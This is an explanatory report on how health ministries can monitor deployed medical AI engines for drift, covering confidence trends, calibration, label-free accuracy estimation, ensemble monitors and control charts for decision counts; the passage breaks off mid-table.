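# How Health Ministries Can Monitor Medical AI in Use: Confidence, Decision Volume and Drift

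## Why do medical AI engines need watching after approval?

A medical AI engine is a computer program that takes patient data, such as an X-ray, blood results or a hospital record, and returns a finding, a risk score or a decision. Hospitals use engines to look for tumours on scans, to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and to sort patients by urgency. In most countries a regulator examines the evidence for an engine before it goes on sale. Post-deployment monitoring means checking afterwards whether the engine still performs as well in daily use as it did in its maker's tests.

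Those tests often provide limited evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices by December 5, 2025. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 analysis of the agency's database, only 34 of them had a link to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients first and records their results later, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found that few FDA summaries disclosed a study design. Most that did described retrospective studies, in which the maker runs the engine on stored cases.

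### From a scan to a decision

A hypothetical engine looks for one disease on chest X-rays. It receives each image as a grid of brightness values and runs them through a long calculation. The maker trained the engine by adjusting this calculation on many past images until the output matched the known diagnoses. The calculation produces a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the image resembles those of diseased patients. The engine then makes a decision by comparing the score with a threshold, say 0.5, and flags the patient for a doctor's attention if the score is above it. The engine's confidence is the larger of the score and one minus the score, so a score of 0.97 (almost certainly diseased) and a score of 0.03 (almost certainly healthy) both give a confidence of 0.97.

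Checking whether an engine's decisions are right requires labels, which are the true answers for each case, obtained from follow-up, biopsy or expert review. With labels, a hospital can calculate the engine's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag).

Suppose that 20 hospitals each send this engine 1,000 scans a week, that 5% of the patients have the disease, and that sensitivity is 90% and specificity 95%. In an average week at one hospital the scans divide like this:

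| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

The flag rate, the share of processed cases that the engine marks as positive, follows from the other three figures:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

That gives 92.5 flags per 1,000 scans. Of these, 45 belong to diseased patients, so the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the disease) is 45 ÷ 92.5, or 48.6%. A flag from this engine is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though the engine is correct on 94.75% of scans. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is rare, because a program that never flagged anybody would be right on 95% of these scans.

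Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely the engine's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how these systems degrade, explain it in terms of risk: of the patients a well-calibrated engine scores at 0.8, about 80% turn out to have the condition. An engine can rank patients perfectly from least to most ill and still be badly calibrated if all its scores are too high or too low.

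### What changes after approval

A test before approval measures an engine's performance on particular patients and machines during a particular period. Guan and colleagues distinguish differences between places from changes over time. Differences between places matter from the first day, because an approved engine may be used at a hospital whose patients and equipment were not part of the test.

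An engine's performance can change over time even if it stays at the same site. A radiology department may replace its scanners, and the new images have a different contrast. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory that buys new instruments, which shifts the blood values. The population of a district may grow younger, or a neighbouring clinic may close and its sickest patients arrive. When hospitals revise their diagnosis codes, an engine that takes those codes as input gets different data for the same illness. A new treatment may save patients whom a risk engine still marks as likely to die because it was trained only on older records.

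The engine may change too. Vendors issue updates, and retraining on new cases can erase what an engine learned from old ones. Al-Horani and Tadesse give the example of an imaging engine that loses the ability to recognise rare tumour patterns in this way. Staff also change how they use the engine. Doctors who have come to rely on its alerts may stop questioning the false ones, and care then gets worse even though the engine's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

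How quickly this does damage varies a good deal. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million Maryland discharge records from 2016 to 2018, in which four models that predict death in hospital remained effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. Researchers found strong evidence of decline in five heart surgery risk models that they tracked on British data from 2012 to 2019. Seven models of acute kidney injury kept their ability to rank patients by risk over nine years, but their calibration worsened. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this, and its doctors would have kept reading risk figures that no longer matched patients' outcomes.

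The review also covers GPT-4, an older general-purpose language model from OpenAI. When researchers repeated questions from a radiology training exam several months later, GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. This shows that a product can behave differently under the same name, but it is limited evidence of decline, because a different answer isn't necessarily worse and language models can vary from one run to the next.

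All these are slow or hidden changes across many cases. Guan and colleagues distinguish them from sudden failures, in which a single strange input, such as an unreadable image, can produce a confident wrong answer even when other cases are normal. Checking each incoming image suits that problem better than monitoring trends.

### Four kinds of drift

"Drift" is the general word for such changes. The usual way to distinguish its kinds is to write X for the data that reach the engine and Y for the true answer. P(X) then describes which data arrive and how often, P(Y) is how common the disease is, and P(Y | X) is how likely the disease is given a particular image or record.

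Input drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the data an engine receives. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the link between the data and disease stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of an engine that was trained on elderly patients and is now used for younger ones.

Prevalence shift, or label shift, is a change in how common a disease is, P(Y), while the way diseased and healthy patients present stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives seasonal influenza as an example. A pure prevalence shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, but it changes the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. If the share of diseased patients in the chest X-ray example doubled to 10%, the positive predictive value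 would rise from 48.6% to 66.7% even though the engine had not changed. Calibration also suffers. An engine from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may give risk estimates that are too low in a hospital where 20% do.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of an answer Y given the data X, which means the same data now correspond to a different answer. A new clinical guideline can cause this overnight by redefining who counts as having a condition.

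Performance drift is a change in the engine's accuracy, whatever the cause. Dolin and colleagues define harmful drift as a drop from the earlier level of performance that exceeds a tolerance chosen on clinical grounds. Whether a drop exceeds the tolerance can depend on which performance measure is used. If the example engine's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss 10 diseased patients per 1,000 scans instead of 5. Its overall accuracy would fall only from 94.75% to 94.25%, so a rule that tolerated a one-point loss of accuracy would not flag the doubling in missed patients.

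In practice, the kinds of drift overlap. An outbreak makes a disease more common, and it also changes the inputs, because more of the incoming images show the disease. Drift in the data does not always hurt performance. An engine may handle images from a new scanner as well as it handled those from the old one. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose two separate tests, one for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has fallen.

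Only labels can reveal pure concept drift, in which the correct readings change but the mix of incoming images does not. An ordinary image-reading engine with fixed software gives the same image the same score every time. If the mix of images stays the same, so do the scores, the confidence and the number of flags, however inaccurate the scores have become.

### Watching without the answers

Dolin and colleagues report that labels are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable after deployment. They also describe current checks as manual and sporadic, so clinicians may notice a decline only after it has done harm. For a slow-growing cancer, the true answer may take years to appear, and the hospital may never learn it if the patient moves away.

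Missed cases are also harder to find than false alarms. In the X-ray example, doctors examine the 92.5 flagged patients as part of normal care, so they discover the false alarms. The 5 missed patients are among the 907.5 whom nobody has a reason to call back, about one in 180. Measuring the positive predictive value therefore takes fairly little extra work, while measuring sensitivity means checking many healthy people. Follow-up, expert re-reading of samples and statistical estimates can provide some of the missing information, but they require extra resources.

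So monitors mostly watch substitute measures that are available immediately for every case. They compare each one with a baseline, a reference period when the engine was known to work. They treat a large departure from the baseline as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate but not proof of harm.

One substitute for measuring accuracy is the engine's average confidence. If it falls, the engine may be processing cases unlike those it was trained on. Another is decision volume, which is how many cases the engine processes in a period and how many get each outcome. A jump from 92 flags a week to 140 at one hospital, for example, needs an explanation. The third is drift in the input data, such as a change in the age of the patients, the make of the scanner or the brightness of the images. Guan and colleagues list output confidence and the frequency of each prediction among the things to monitor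 when labels are missing, alongside tests on the inputs. Each of these measures can change while accuracy stays the same.

Who should monitor the engines is less settled. The maker knows the software and its versions, but may never learn what happened to the patients. A hospital holds images, records and later diagnoses, but only for its own patients. The regulator can restrict a device. The ministry, which runs or funds the health system, could compare all 20 hospitals in the example. In some countries, one body is both regulator and ministry.

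Norway's Directorate of Health, Helsedirektoratet, addresses its guidance to the organisation that uses the engine. The guidance lists checks on the quality and format of incoming data, tests of each new version on a fixed set of cases, and a record of where predictions and clinical outcomes disagree. The directorate also asks for more extensive monitoring of engines that act more autonomously. The EU's AI Act adds legal duties to this list, which is already long for a small hospital.

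### How rare monitoring plans are

A scoping review of FDA approvals, published in *NPJ Digital Medicine* in October 2024, found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in the public summaries of 62 of 692 AI devices, or 9%. Writers on this subject repeat that figure more than any other, usually as a broader claim. Dolin and colleagues, citing the review, state that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan. But the reviewers counted only what the summaries contained, and a maker may monitor its product without putting the plan in a public summary.

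Newer documents look no better. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence of what they call traceability, which includes logging, audit, quality control and continuous evaluation. They found it in 43 of 519 summaries, or 8.3%. They had already excluded 586 of the 1,105 summaries they screened because those contained nothing relevant to any of the study's criteria; including them lowers the share to about 4%. Much of the evidence concerned version control and technical records rather than the monitoring of engines in use. Reporting across all the study's criteria showed no significant improvement over the five years.

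*Benefit-Risk Reporting* found reports of adverse events after marketing for 5.2% of the AI devices it covered, and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for other devices on the same approval route. The engines may be safer, but low rates would also be expected if nobody was monitoring them. Someone has to notice a problem before reporting it, and a scan on which the engine missed a disease looks to staff like any other normal scan.

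Governments are not much further along. The OECD's *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) surveys the organisation's 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. Under the heading of oversight, measurement and monitoring, it rates 18% of them as having acted, another 18% as having partly acted and 55% as having nothing in place, with no usable answer for the rest. Despite the broad heading, the survey measured only whether a country has a national oversight body for AI in health. Seven do: Belgium, France, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom. A country may have such a body and still collect no data from engines in use, or may lack one but have a device regulator that collects the data. The survey also found that 61% of members have a national approach to approving medical devices that contain AI, more than three times the share with a body to oversee its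 use.

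## What does a trend in the engine's confidence show?

Confidence is easy to collect because the engine already computes a score for every scan. But a ministry can use a fall in confidence to estimate accuracy only by assuming that the scores are well calibrated, and the changes it most wants to detect can also spoil the calibration.

### What to plot

The basic chart shows each hospital's mean confidence by week as a separate line, with marks for software updates and new scanners. Each hospital needs its own line because a national average hides local problems. If mean confidence at one of the 20 hospitals in the X-ray example fell from 94.75% to 90%, the average for all 20 would fall by only 0.24 points.

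A hospital's mean confidence can also hide a group of low-confidence scans. Suppose the engine has a confidence of 0.95 on every scan at one hospital, while at another it has 0.99 on 900 scans a week and 0.59 on the other 100. Both means are 0.95, but at the second hospital 100 patients a week get an answer only slightly better than a coin toss. The standard deviation shows the difference, because it is zero at the first hospital and 0.12 at the second.

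The share of scans with scores near the threshold, for instance between 0.4 and 0.6, is worth tracking separately because small changes in an image can reverse these decisions. If a new scanner produces slightly darker images and every score drops by 0.05, a scan at 0.52 loses its flag, while a scan at 0.97 keeps it. The more scans there are near the threshold, the more such a change will alter the number of flags.

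A weekly histogram counts how many scores fall into each of, say, 20 equal steps between 0 and 1. It should use the score rather than the confidence, because scores of 0.03 and 0.97 have the same confidence but opposite meanings. A histogram can show patterns that the summary figures miss, such as a spike at a single value caused by blank images. A ministry needs only these 20 counts from each hospital to estimate the mean, the spread and the share of scores near the threshold, and to run the same statistical tests that monitors use to detect changes in the distribution of input data.

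### Why mean confidence can equal accuracy

Write S for the engine's confidence in an answer, and let C be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In these symbols, perfect calibration means that P(C = 1 | S = s) = s for every value s, so 90% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Averaging over all scans gives

mean confidence = E[S] = E[P(C = 1 | S)] = P(C = 1) = expected accuracy

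*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under this condition, mean confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy and gets closer to the true accuracy as the number of cases grows. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves the same identity for each answer separately, so it holds for flagged scans alone and for unflagged scans alone.

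The example engine does not meet the condition. It flags scans that score above 0.5, so if it were calibrated, more than half of its flags would be right, but only 48.6% are. Its scores for flagged scans must be too high, which can happen when the training images contained more disease than the hospital sees. The usual remedy is a calibration map, which replaces each raw score with the share of labelled scans at that score that turned out to be diseased. The engine still flags the same scans, but a raw score of 0.5 might become a corrected score of 0.2. Confidence then has to mean the probability that the engine's answer is right. For a flagged scan, this is the corrected score, even if it is below 0.5, and for an unflagged scan it is one minus the corrected score.

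After a perfect correction, the 92.5 flagged scans have a mean confidence of 0.4865 and the 907.5 unflagged scans have a mean of 0.9945. Together they give

(92.5 × 0.4865 + 907.5 × 0.9945) ÷ 1,000 = 0.9475

which is the engine's accuracy. If mean confidence then falls to 90%, the same reasoning predicts 100 wrong answers a week at that hospital instead of 52.5. Chance alone could not plausibly explain such a fall. With 1,000 scans a week, random variation in either mean confidence or accuracy has a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points.

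Mean confidence predicts accuracy only while the engine's scores remain calibrated. A software update might lower every confidence score without changing any decisions. Mean confidence would then fall to 90% while accuracy stayed at 94.75%.

### Calibration error and calibration drift

The standard measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts labelled cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

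ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

The choice of bins affects the result. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width. Kivimäki and colleagues use 20 bins with equal numbers of cases, which makes the result depend less on the number of bins. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, also describes maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, and warns that a bin with very few cases can distort it.

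When disease is rare, the ECE can be low even if the engine's confidence is far off on flagged scans. Suppose that before correction the example engine had a mean confidence of 0.80 on flagged scans and 0.99 on unflagged ones. With those two groups as bins, the ECE is 0.0925 × 0.3135 + 0.9075 × 0.0045, or 3.3%, but the scores overstate a flagged patient's chance of disease by 31 percentage points. A ministry should ask vendors for the calibration error of flagged and unflagged cases separately.

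Calibration can drift while the software stays the same. Guan and colleagues attribute the worsening calibration of the seven kidney-injury models to changes in how often the injury occurred and in how the patients' data related to it. A change in prevalence alone can cause this. If the share of diseased patients in the X-ray example doubles to 10%, a scan that the baseline calibration map still gives a corrected score of 0.486 has a 66.7% chance of showing disease. A ministry cannot detect this shift from the confidence chart alone, because measuring ECE again requires new labels.

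### Three methods of estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods are meant to improve on the plain mean. Each uses labelled baseline cases to start with, and then needs only the confidence scores of new cases.

Difference of confidences assumes that the engine is overconfident by a constant amount. It subtracts any fall in mean confidence from the accuracy measured at baseline:

estimated accuracy = baseline accuracy − (baseline mean confidence − current mean confidence)

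The uncorrected X-ray engine has a mean confidence of 97.2% and an accuracy of 94.75%. If its mean confidence falls to 95.2%, its estimated accuracy falls by the same two percentage points, to 92.75%. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) introduced this method after finding that mean confidence alone gave overly optimistic predictions of accuracy. The original version also trains a small regression model on artificially altered images to learn how far accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence.

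Average thresholded confidence replaces the mean with a count. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a cut-off t so that the share of baseline cases with confidence above t equals the baseline accuracy. The estimate for new cases is the share that exceeds the same cut-off:

estimated accuracy = (new cases with confidence above t) ÷ (all new cases)

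If 94.75% of baseline scans have a confidence above 0.62, then the cut-off, t, is 0.62. If 91% of this month's scans exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 91%. This cut-off is separate from the threshold for flagging a patient. The method does not need calibrated scores, but it assumes that the baseline cut-off still suits the new cases.

Confidence-based performance estimation also separates missed patients from false alarms. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, treat each corrected score as the probability that the patient has the disease and add the scores up:

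- true positives = sum of the scores of flagged cases
- false positives = number of flagged cases − true positives
- false negatives = sum of the scores of unflagged cases
- true negatives = number of unflagged cases − false negatives

For the X-ray engine, the flagged scores add up to 45 and the unflagged scores to 5, so the estimated sensitivity is 45 ÷ 50, or 90%. Sensitivity is the figure that matters most for missed disease, but this estimate is fragile because it depends on the calibration of very small scores. The 5 missed patients come from 907.5 scores that average 0.0055. If the engine reported those scores half a percentage point too high, the estimate would rise to 9.5 missed patients and sensitivity would fall to 82.5%, while estimated accuracy would move by less than half a point.

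Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of change. They describe a case in which input drift and prevalence shift produce identical unlabelled data but different error rates. No calculation on that data can distinguish the two, so every method depends on an assumption about which kind of drift has occurred.

### Results on medical data

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to the running example in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They used three public collections totalling almost half a million chest X-rays to train engines to detect fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. They then estimated each engine's performance on unused images from its own collection and on images from the other two. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points for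 images from the engine's own collection and about 5 points for images from the others. The second error is about as large as the fall from 94.75% to 90% that a ministry would want to detect.

Flühmann and colleagues also built versions of the first two methods that treat flagged and unflagged cases separately, to estimate sensitivity and positive predictive value. A version of average thresholded confidence did best overall. Confidence-based performance estimation estimated positive predictive value very poorly, probably because the scores were poorly calibrated. The researchers then varied the share of diseased patients from 5% to 95%. With every method, estimates were very close to the true values at the original 38% and became less accurate as the share moved away from that figure. They recommend combining these estimates with checks for changes in the data.

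Kivimäki and colleagues tested confidence-based performance estimation on eight datasets covering subjects such as education, income and health. The datasets were tables rather than images, and the method was tested in batches of 500 cases. On data like the training data, the method's accuracy estimates for three health tasks were off by about 0.4 points or less on average. The table gives results for the same models on data from a different population or setting.

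| Prediction task | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data | Calibration error on shifted data | Error of the accuracy estimate on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 3.9% | 3.6 points |
| Hospital readmission | 66.6% | 62.5% | 4.1% | 1.9 points |
| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 14.8% | 6.2 points |

For hypertension, the error in the estimate was nearly as large as the fall in accuracy. For diabetes, the model's accuracy on familiar data was 87.7%, and the method estimated it almost perfectly. But the model's sensitivity was only 12.3%, meaning that it missed about seven in eight people with diabetes. A ministry that plotted only estimated accuracy would not have learned this.

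Newer work has reduced the errors but not removed them. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction for each possible answer and combines several measures of confidence. It builds partly on temperature scaling, which divides the engine's raw outputs by a fixed number before converting them into probabilities. A number above 1 lowers the engine's confidence. They tested the tool on skin-lesion images from seven outside collections, MRI scans from other sites and scanners, and two sets of everyday photographs.

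Averaged over the skin-lesion task and the two photograph tasks, MOVAL's estimates were off by 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for positive predictive value. Li and colleagues say the tool works best when the labelling rules, patient population and prevalence stay the same, and that it is suitable when the scanner or imaging protocol changes. When the disease is extremely rare or its prevalence has changed, they advise treating the estimate of positive predictive value as only a rough guide and checking it against a modest labelled sample.

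Tests have given conflicting results about which method is best. Garg and colleagues found average thresholded confidence two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on general image and text data. In simulations with a simple boundary between the two answers, Kivimäki and colleagues found that mean confidence after correction was more accurate, with an average error of 1.3 points compared with about 5 for average thresholded confidence. The error of the corrected mean rose almost in step with calibration error, with a correlation of 0.98, so a hospital has more to gain from good calibration than from switching between formulas.

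In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) describe a method meant to keep the calibration up to date. They give more weight to baseline cases that resemble the new patients, refit the calibration map with these weights and estimate performance from the corrected scores. Kivimäki (2025) reports in *Confidence-based monitoring* that this method beat the other methods on more than 900 combinations of models and US census data. He gives no guarantee for concept drift or for kinds of input absent from the baseline.

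### High confidence in wrong answers

None of these methods reliably detects concept drift, because it can leave every score unchanged. Unfamiliar images cause a separate problem. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) shows image-recognition networks making highly confident mistakes on ages, breeds and species missing from their training data. A yes/no engine has to divide its probability between two answers, even for an image unlike any it was trained on.

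In one extreme simulation by Kivimäki and colleagues, the accuracy of a simple model fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, little better than chance, as harder cases became more common. The accuracy estimated from its corrected mean confidence was still about 79%, 27 points too high, so a chart of that estimate would have looked almost flat.

Shortcuts in the training data can have a similar effect. Flühmann and colleagues added two white bars to chest X-rays, mostly those of diseased patients, and trained an engine that learned to rely on the bars. They then raised the share of images in which the bars pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell further than the estimates did. A real engine could likewise learn to rely on the markings of a portable X-ray machine if hospitals use that machine mainly for their sickest patients.

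Confidence can even rise as care gets worse. Suppose a new scanner blurs small lesions and the example engine's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The engine then misses 5 more diseased patients at that hospital each week. If their blurred scans resemble healthy ones, the engine's confidence on those 5 scans rises from about 0.49 to 0.99. Mean confidence rises from 94.75% to 95.0%, while accuracy falls to 94.25% and the number of missed patients doubles.

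Steady confidence is weak evidence that an engine is safe. A fall in confidence is better evidence that something has changed, although the cause may be harmless, such as a clinic starting to refer more difficult cases.

Confidence is also a limited guide to individual patients. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (2026) examined an engine that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans and reports a confidence score with each result. The engine's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random patient with a bleed above a random patient without one, was 0.797 for all scans and 0.865 for scans with a confidence above 60%. Sending the less confident results to a radiologist would have added 73 scans to review, or 2.46%. That is little extra work for a real gain, but 16 of the engine's 19 missed bleeds had a confidence above 60%, so this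 rule would not have caught them.

### When the vendor hides the scores

Many commercial engines show only a final answer, without a confidence score. At Stanford University, Fang, Johnston and colleagues developed a substitute for that score called the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), described in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025). They trained five models of different designs to detect brain bleeds. Each model reads the same CT scan as the engine and gives its own yes or no. The percentage of the five that match the engine's answer is used in place of its confidence score. The method is modelled on asking several doctors for an opinion, and it needs no access to the engine's scores, software or training data. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes a wider family of methods based on the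 idea that agreement within a group of models tracks accuracy.

The Stanford team tested the EMM on 2,919 CT studies with an FDA-cleared engine. These were the results:

| | Engine right | Engine wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the engine | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Errors were about four times as likely when the models disagreed, so disagreement is a useful warning. But the models fully agreed in 138 of the engine's 592 errors, or 23%. Most of these errors involved scans that showed either a very faint bleed or something that closely resembled one. Models trained for the same task can fail on the same images, and their agreement then gives false reassurance.

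The team also set levels of agreement at which a radiologist should trust the engine less. If the engine reported a bleed, a warning was triggered when two or fewer of the five models agreed. If it reported no bleed, a warning was triggered only when all five disagreed. Fang and colleagues compared the rate of false alarms, or warnings about correct answers, with the possible gain in accuracy if radiologists corrected the errors.

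When the engine reported a bleed, the warnings helped at every prevalence tested. Where 5% of patients had a bleed, the relative gain in accuracy was 38%, with false alarms on 0.14% of cases. When the engine reported no bleed, the relative gain at that prevalence was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%. The warnings were therefore least useful for finding missed bleeds where bleeds are rare, which is also where missed bleeds are hardest to find by other means.

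Building an EMM takes a lot of labelled data, and each new disease needs its own set. The Stanford models used up to 18,370 CT studies, though gains were smaller beyond about 10,000. Four or five models worked better than one. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same work, also reports that performance differed by gender, age and racial group. It suggests that governments could require vendors to make monitoring possible as a condition of deployment.

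A ministry could plot the average agreement between the engine and the five monitoring models by week and hospital. The Stanford team proposes this but tested the EMM only on individual cases. Agreement could also stay high while the engine gets worse, because a new scanner could cause the engine and the monitoring models to make the same new mistakes.

### Confidence in language models

Some engines are language models, which summarise records, draft radiology reports or answer doctors' questions. A written answer has no single confidence score, so a monitor has to derive one from token probabilities, a stated percentage or the agreement between repeated answers.

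A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the question has a yes or no answer, the probability of "yes" can serve as a score much like the X-ray engine's. The probability of a full report is less informative because it depends on the wording as well as the finding. For example, the model divides its probability between "left-sided pneumonia" and "pneumonia of the left lung", although they are the same diagnosis. Some vendors withhold token probabilities.

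Ministries can ask the model in any product to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that answers marked 90% are right nine times in ten. Researchers can train models to predict their own accuracy, with mixed results. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained ten models on five sets of non-medical questions and tested them on 38,581 questions. Depending on how far a question was from the training data, the stated confidence followed either how often the model was right or how consistently it gave the same answer. A stated 90% may therefore mean something different for an unusual case than for a routine one.

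The monitor can measure that consistency directly by asking the model the same question ten times, with the usual random variation in the model's wording switched on, and counting how many answers have the same meaning. Eight matching answers give a confidence of 0.8. This needs no access to the model's internal figures, but it takes ten times as much computing, so a hospital might do it for 100 cases a week instead of all 1,000. It also misses any error that the model makes every time.

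There is medical evidence for treating all of these measures with caution. Guan and colleagues warn that a language model without regular updates can give confident but incorrect answers based on outdated or invented information. They also cite research in which GPT-4 got worse over time at radiology questions and interpretation tasks. Ten matching answers on one day do not show that the next version will give the same answer. A hospital needs to record the model version with each confidence figure and set a new baseline after every update.

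These findings do not include a calibration error for any medical language model, so a ministry should ask the vendor to measure one on the task it is buying the engine for. It also needs a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* uses alongside calibration error. An engine that is right on 80% of cases and always states a confidence of 80% has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence cannot help a doctor find the wrong answers. If its accuracy fell to 60% while it still stated 80%, the trend in its confidence would stay flat.

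## What do the number and mix of decisions show?

A ministry can always count an engine's decisions, even if the engine doesn't report confidence scores, because every yes or no is recorded. Counts also reveal failures that don't appear as a change in average confidence. If a hospital's image server stops sending scans, the count drops to zero, but there are no scores to average, so the line on the confidence chart ends.

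### Which counts to keep

A scan can drop out at several points between the scanner and the doctor's decision. A hospital that counts the scans at each point can see where they drop out.

| Count | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Eligible: scans the engine should read | More or fewer patients, or a new pattern of referrals |
| Sent to the engine | A broken connection, or staff who have stopped using the engine |
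| Processed | A backlog, an outage or a change in the number sent |
| Failed | Missing image data, too little memory, an expired security certificate |
| Declined by the engine | Poorer images, or an update that made the engine more cautious |
| Flagged | A change in prevalence, sensitivity, specificity or the threshold |
| Accepted or overridden by staff | A change in accuracy, in how results appear on screen, or in how carefully staff check them |

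Many of these failures are ordinary computer problems. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has an engine called Control Tower that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024) describe plotting the number of times the engine runs each day, which averages about 80,000. A day with zero runs suggests a broken data feed. Their sample of logged errors from 2019 to 2023 includes a server reboot they hadn't been told about and a late overnight database update that spoiled the morning's results.

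The reason results are missing matters as much as how many are missing. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes an open platform that runs imaging engines at hospitals in Montreal and logs skipped scans separately from failed ones. An engine may skip a scan because it does not support that view of the body, which is not a fault, but a failure caused by missing image data needs to be fixed.

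An engine can look more accurate if it declines difficult scans. Suppose an update makes the X-ray engine decline the hardest 10% of scans. Its measured accuracy goes up because only the easier scans are counted, but doctors at each hospital now read 100 difficult scans a week without its help.

### Why a count needs a denominator

A hospital that reports 92 flags in a week looks normal if the engine processed 1,000 scans, a flag rate of 9.2%. If it processed 500, the rate has doubled to 18.4%. It usually makes sense to divide each count by the one before it in the chain: scans sent by eligible scans, flags by scans processed, and acceptances by flags. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), an online guide for academic medical centres, recommends tracking the share of eligible cases that receive the engine's output.

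The share of eligible scans sent to the engine can reveal a problem that the flag rate does not. Suppose a changed setting stops the portable X-ray machine from sending its 200 scans a week. The engine processes the other 800 and flags about 74 of them, so the flag rate is still 9.25%. The only sign of the problem is that the share of eligible scans sent has fallen from 100% to 80%. At the usual prevalence, 10 diseased patients a week now get no reading from the engine, and the true number is probably higher because portable machines are mostly used for patients too ill to move.

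The ministry also has to decide whether to count patients or predictions. Many sepsis engines rescore each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can produce dozens of alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that, across 31,951 hospital stays, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours of a stay reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on. A hospital with many short stays would therefore have a higher alert rate per prediction than one with long stays, even if both used the same engine on equally ill patients.

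### A control chart for flags

A control chart plots a quantity over time between two limits that ordinary chance variation rarely crosses. For the X-ray engine, the expected number of flags per 1,000 scans is 92.5. If each scan has the same independent 9.25% chance of a flag, the standard deviation of the weekly count is

√(1,000 × 0.0925 × 0.9075) = 9.16

Limits set three standard deviations from the mean of 92.5 are about 65 and 120. At one hospital, the count falls outside them by chance in about three weeks out of 1,000, or roughly once every six years. Among 20 hospitals, at least one count will fall outside its limits by chance much more often.

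This chart is less sensitive to changes at small hospitals. At 250 scans a week, the limits are about 9 and 37 flags. If prevalence doubled, the expected count would rise from 23 to 34, which is still within the limits. A small hospital can plot monthly counts instead of weekly ones, but then it waits longer for each point.

Real counts also vary more than the formula assumes. Influenza comes in winter, clinics run on fixed days, and some patients have several scans in a week. If the weekly count at baseline had a standard deviation of 14, the limits would be about 50 and 135. A hospital should calculate its limits from the variation in its own counts, preferably over a full year.

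### The same signal from opposite causes

Suppose the count at one hospital jumps to 135, well above the upper limit of 120. The disease may have become twice as common, or the engine's specificity may have fallen from 95% to 90.5%. The two explanations predict almost exactly the same number of flags:

| Per 1,000 scans | Baseline | Prevalence rises to 10% | Specificity falls to 90.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
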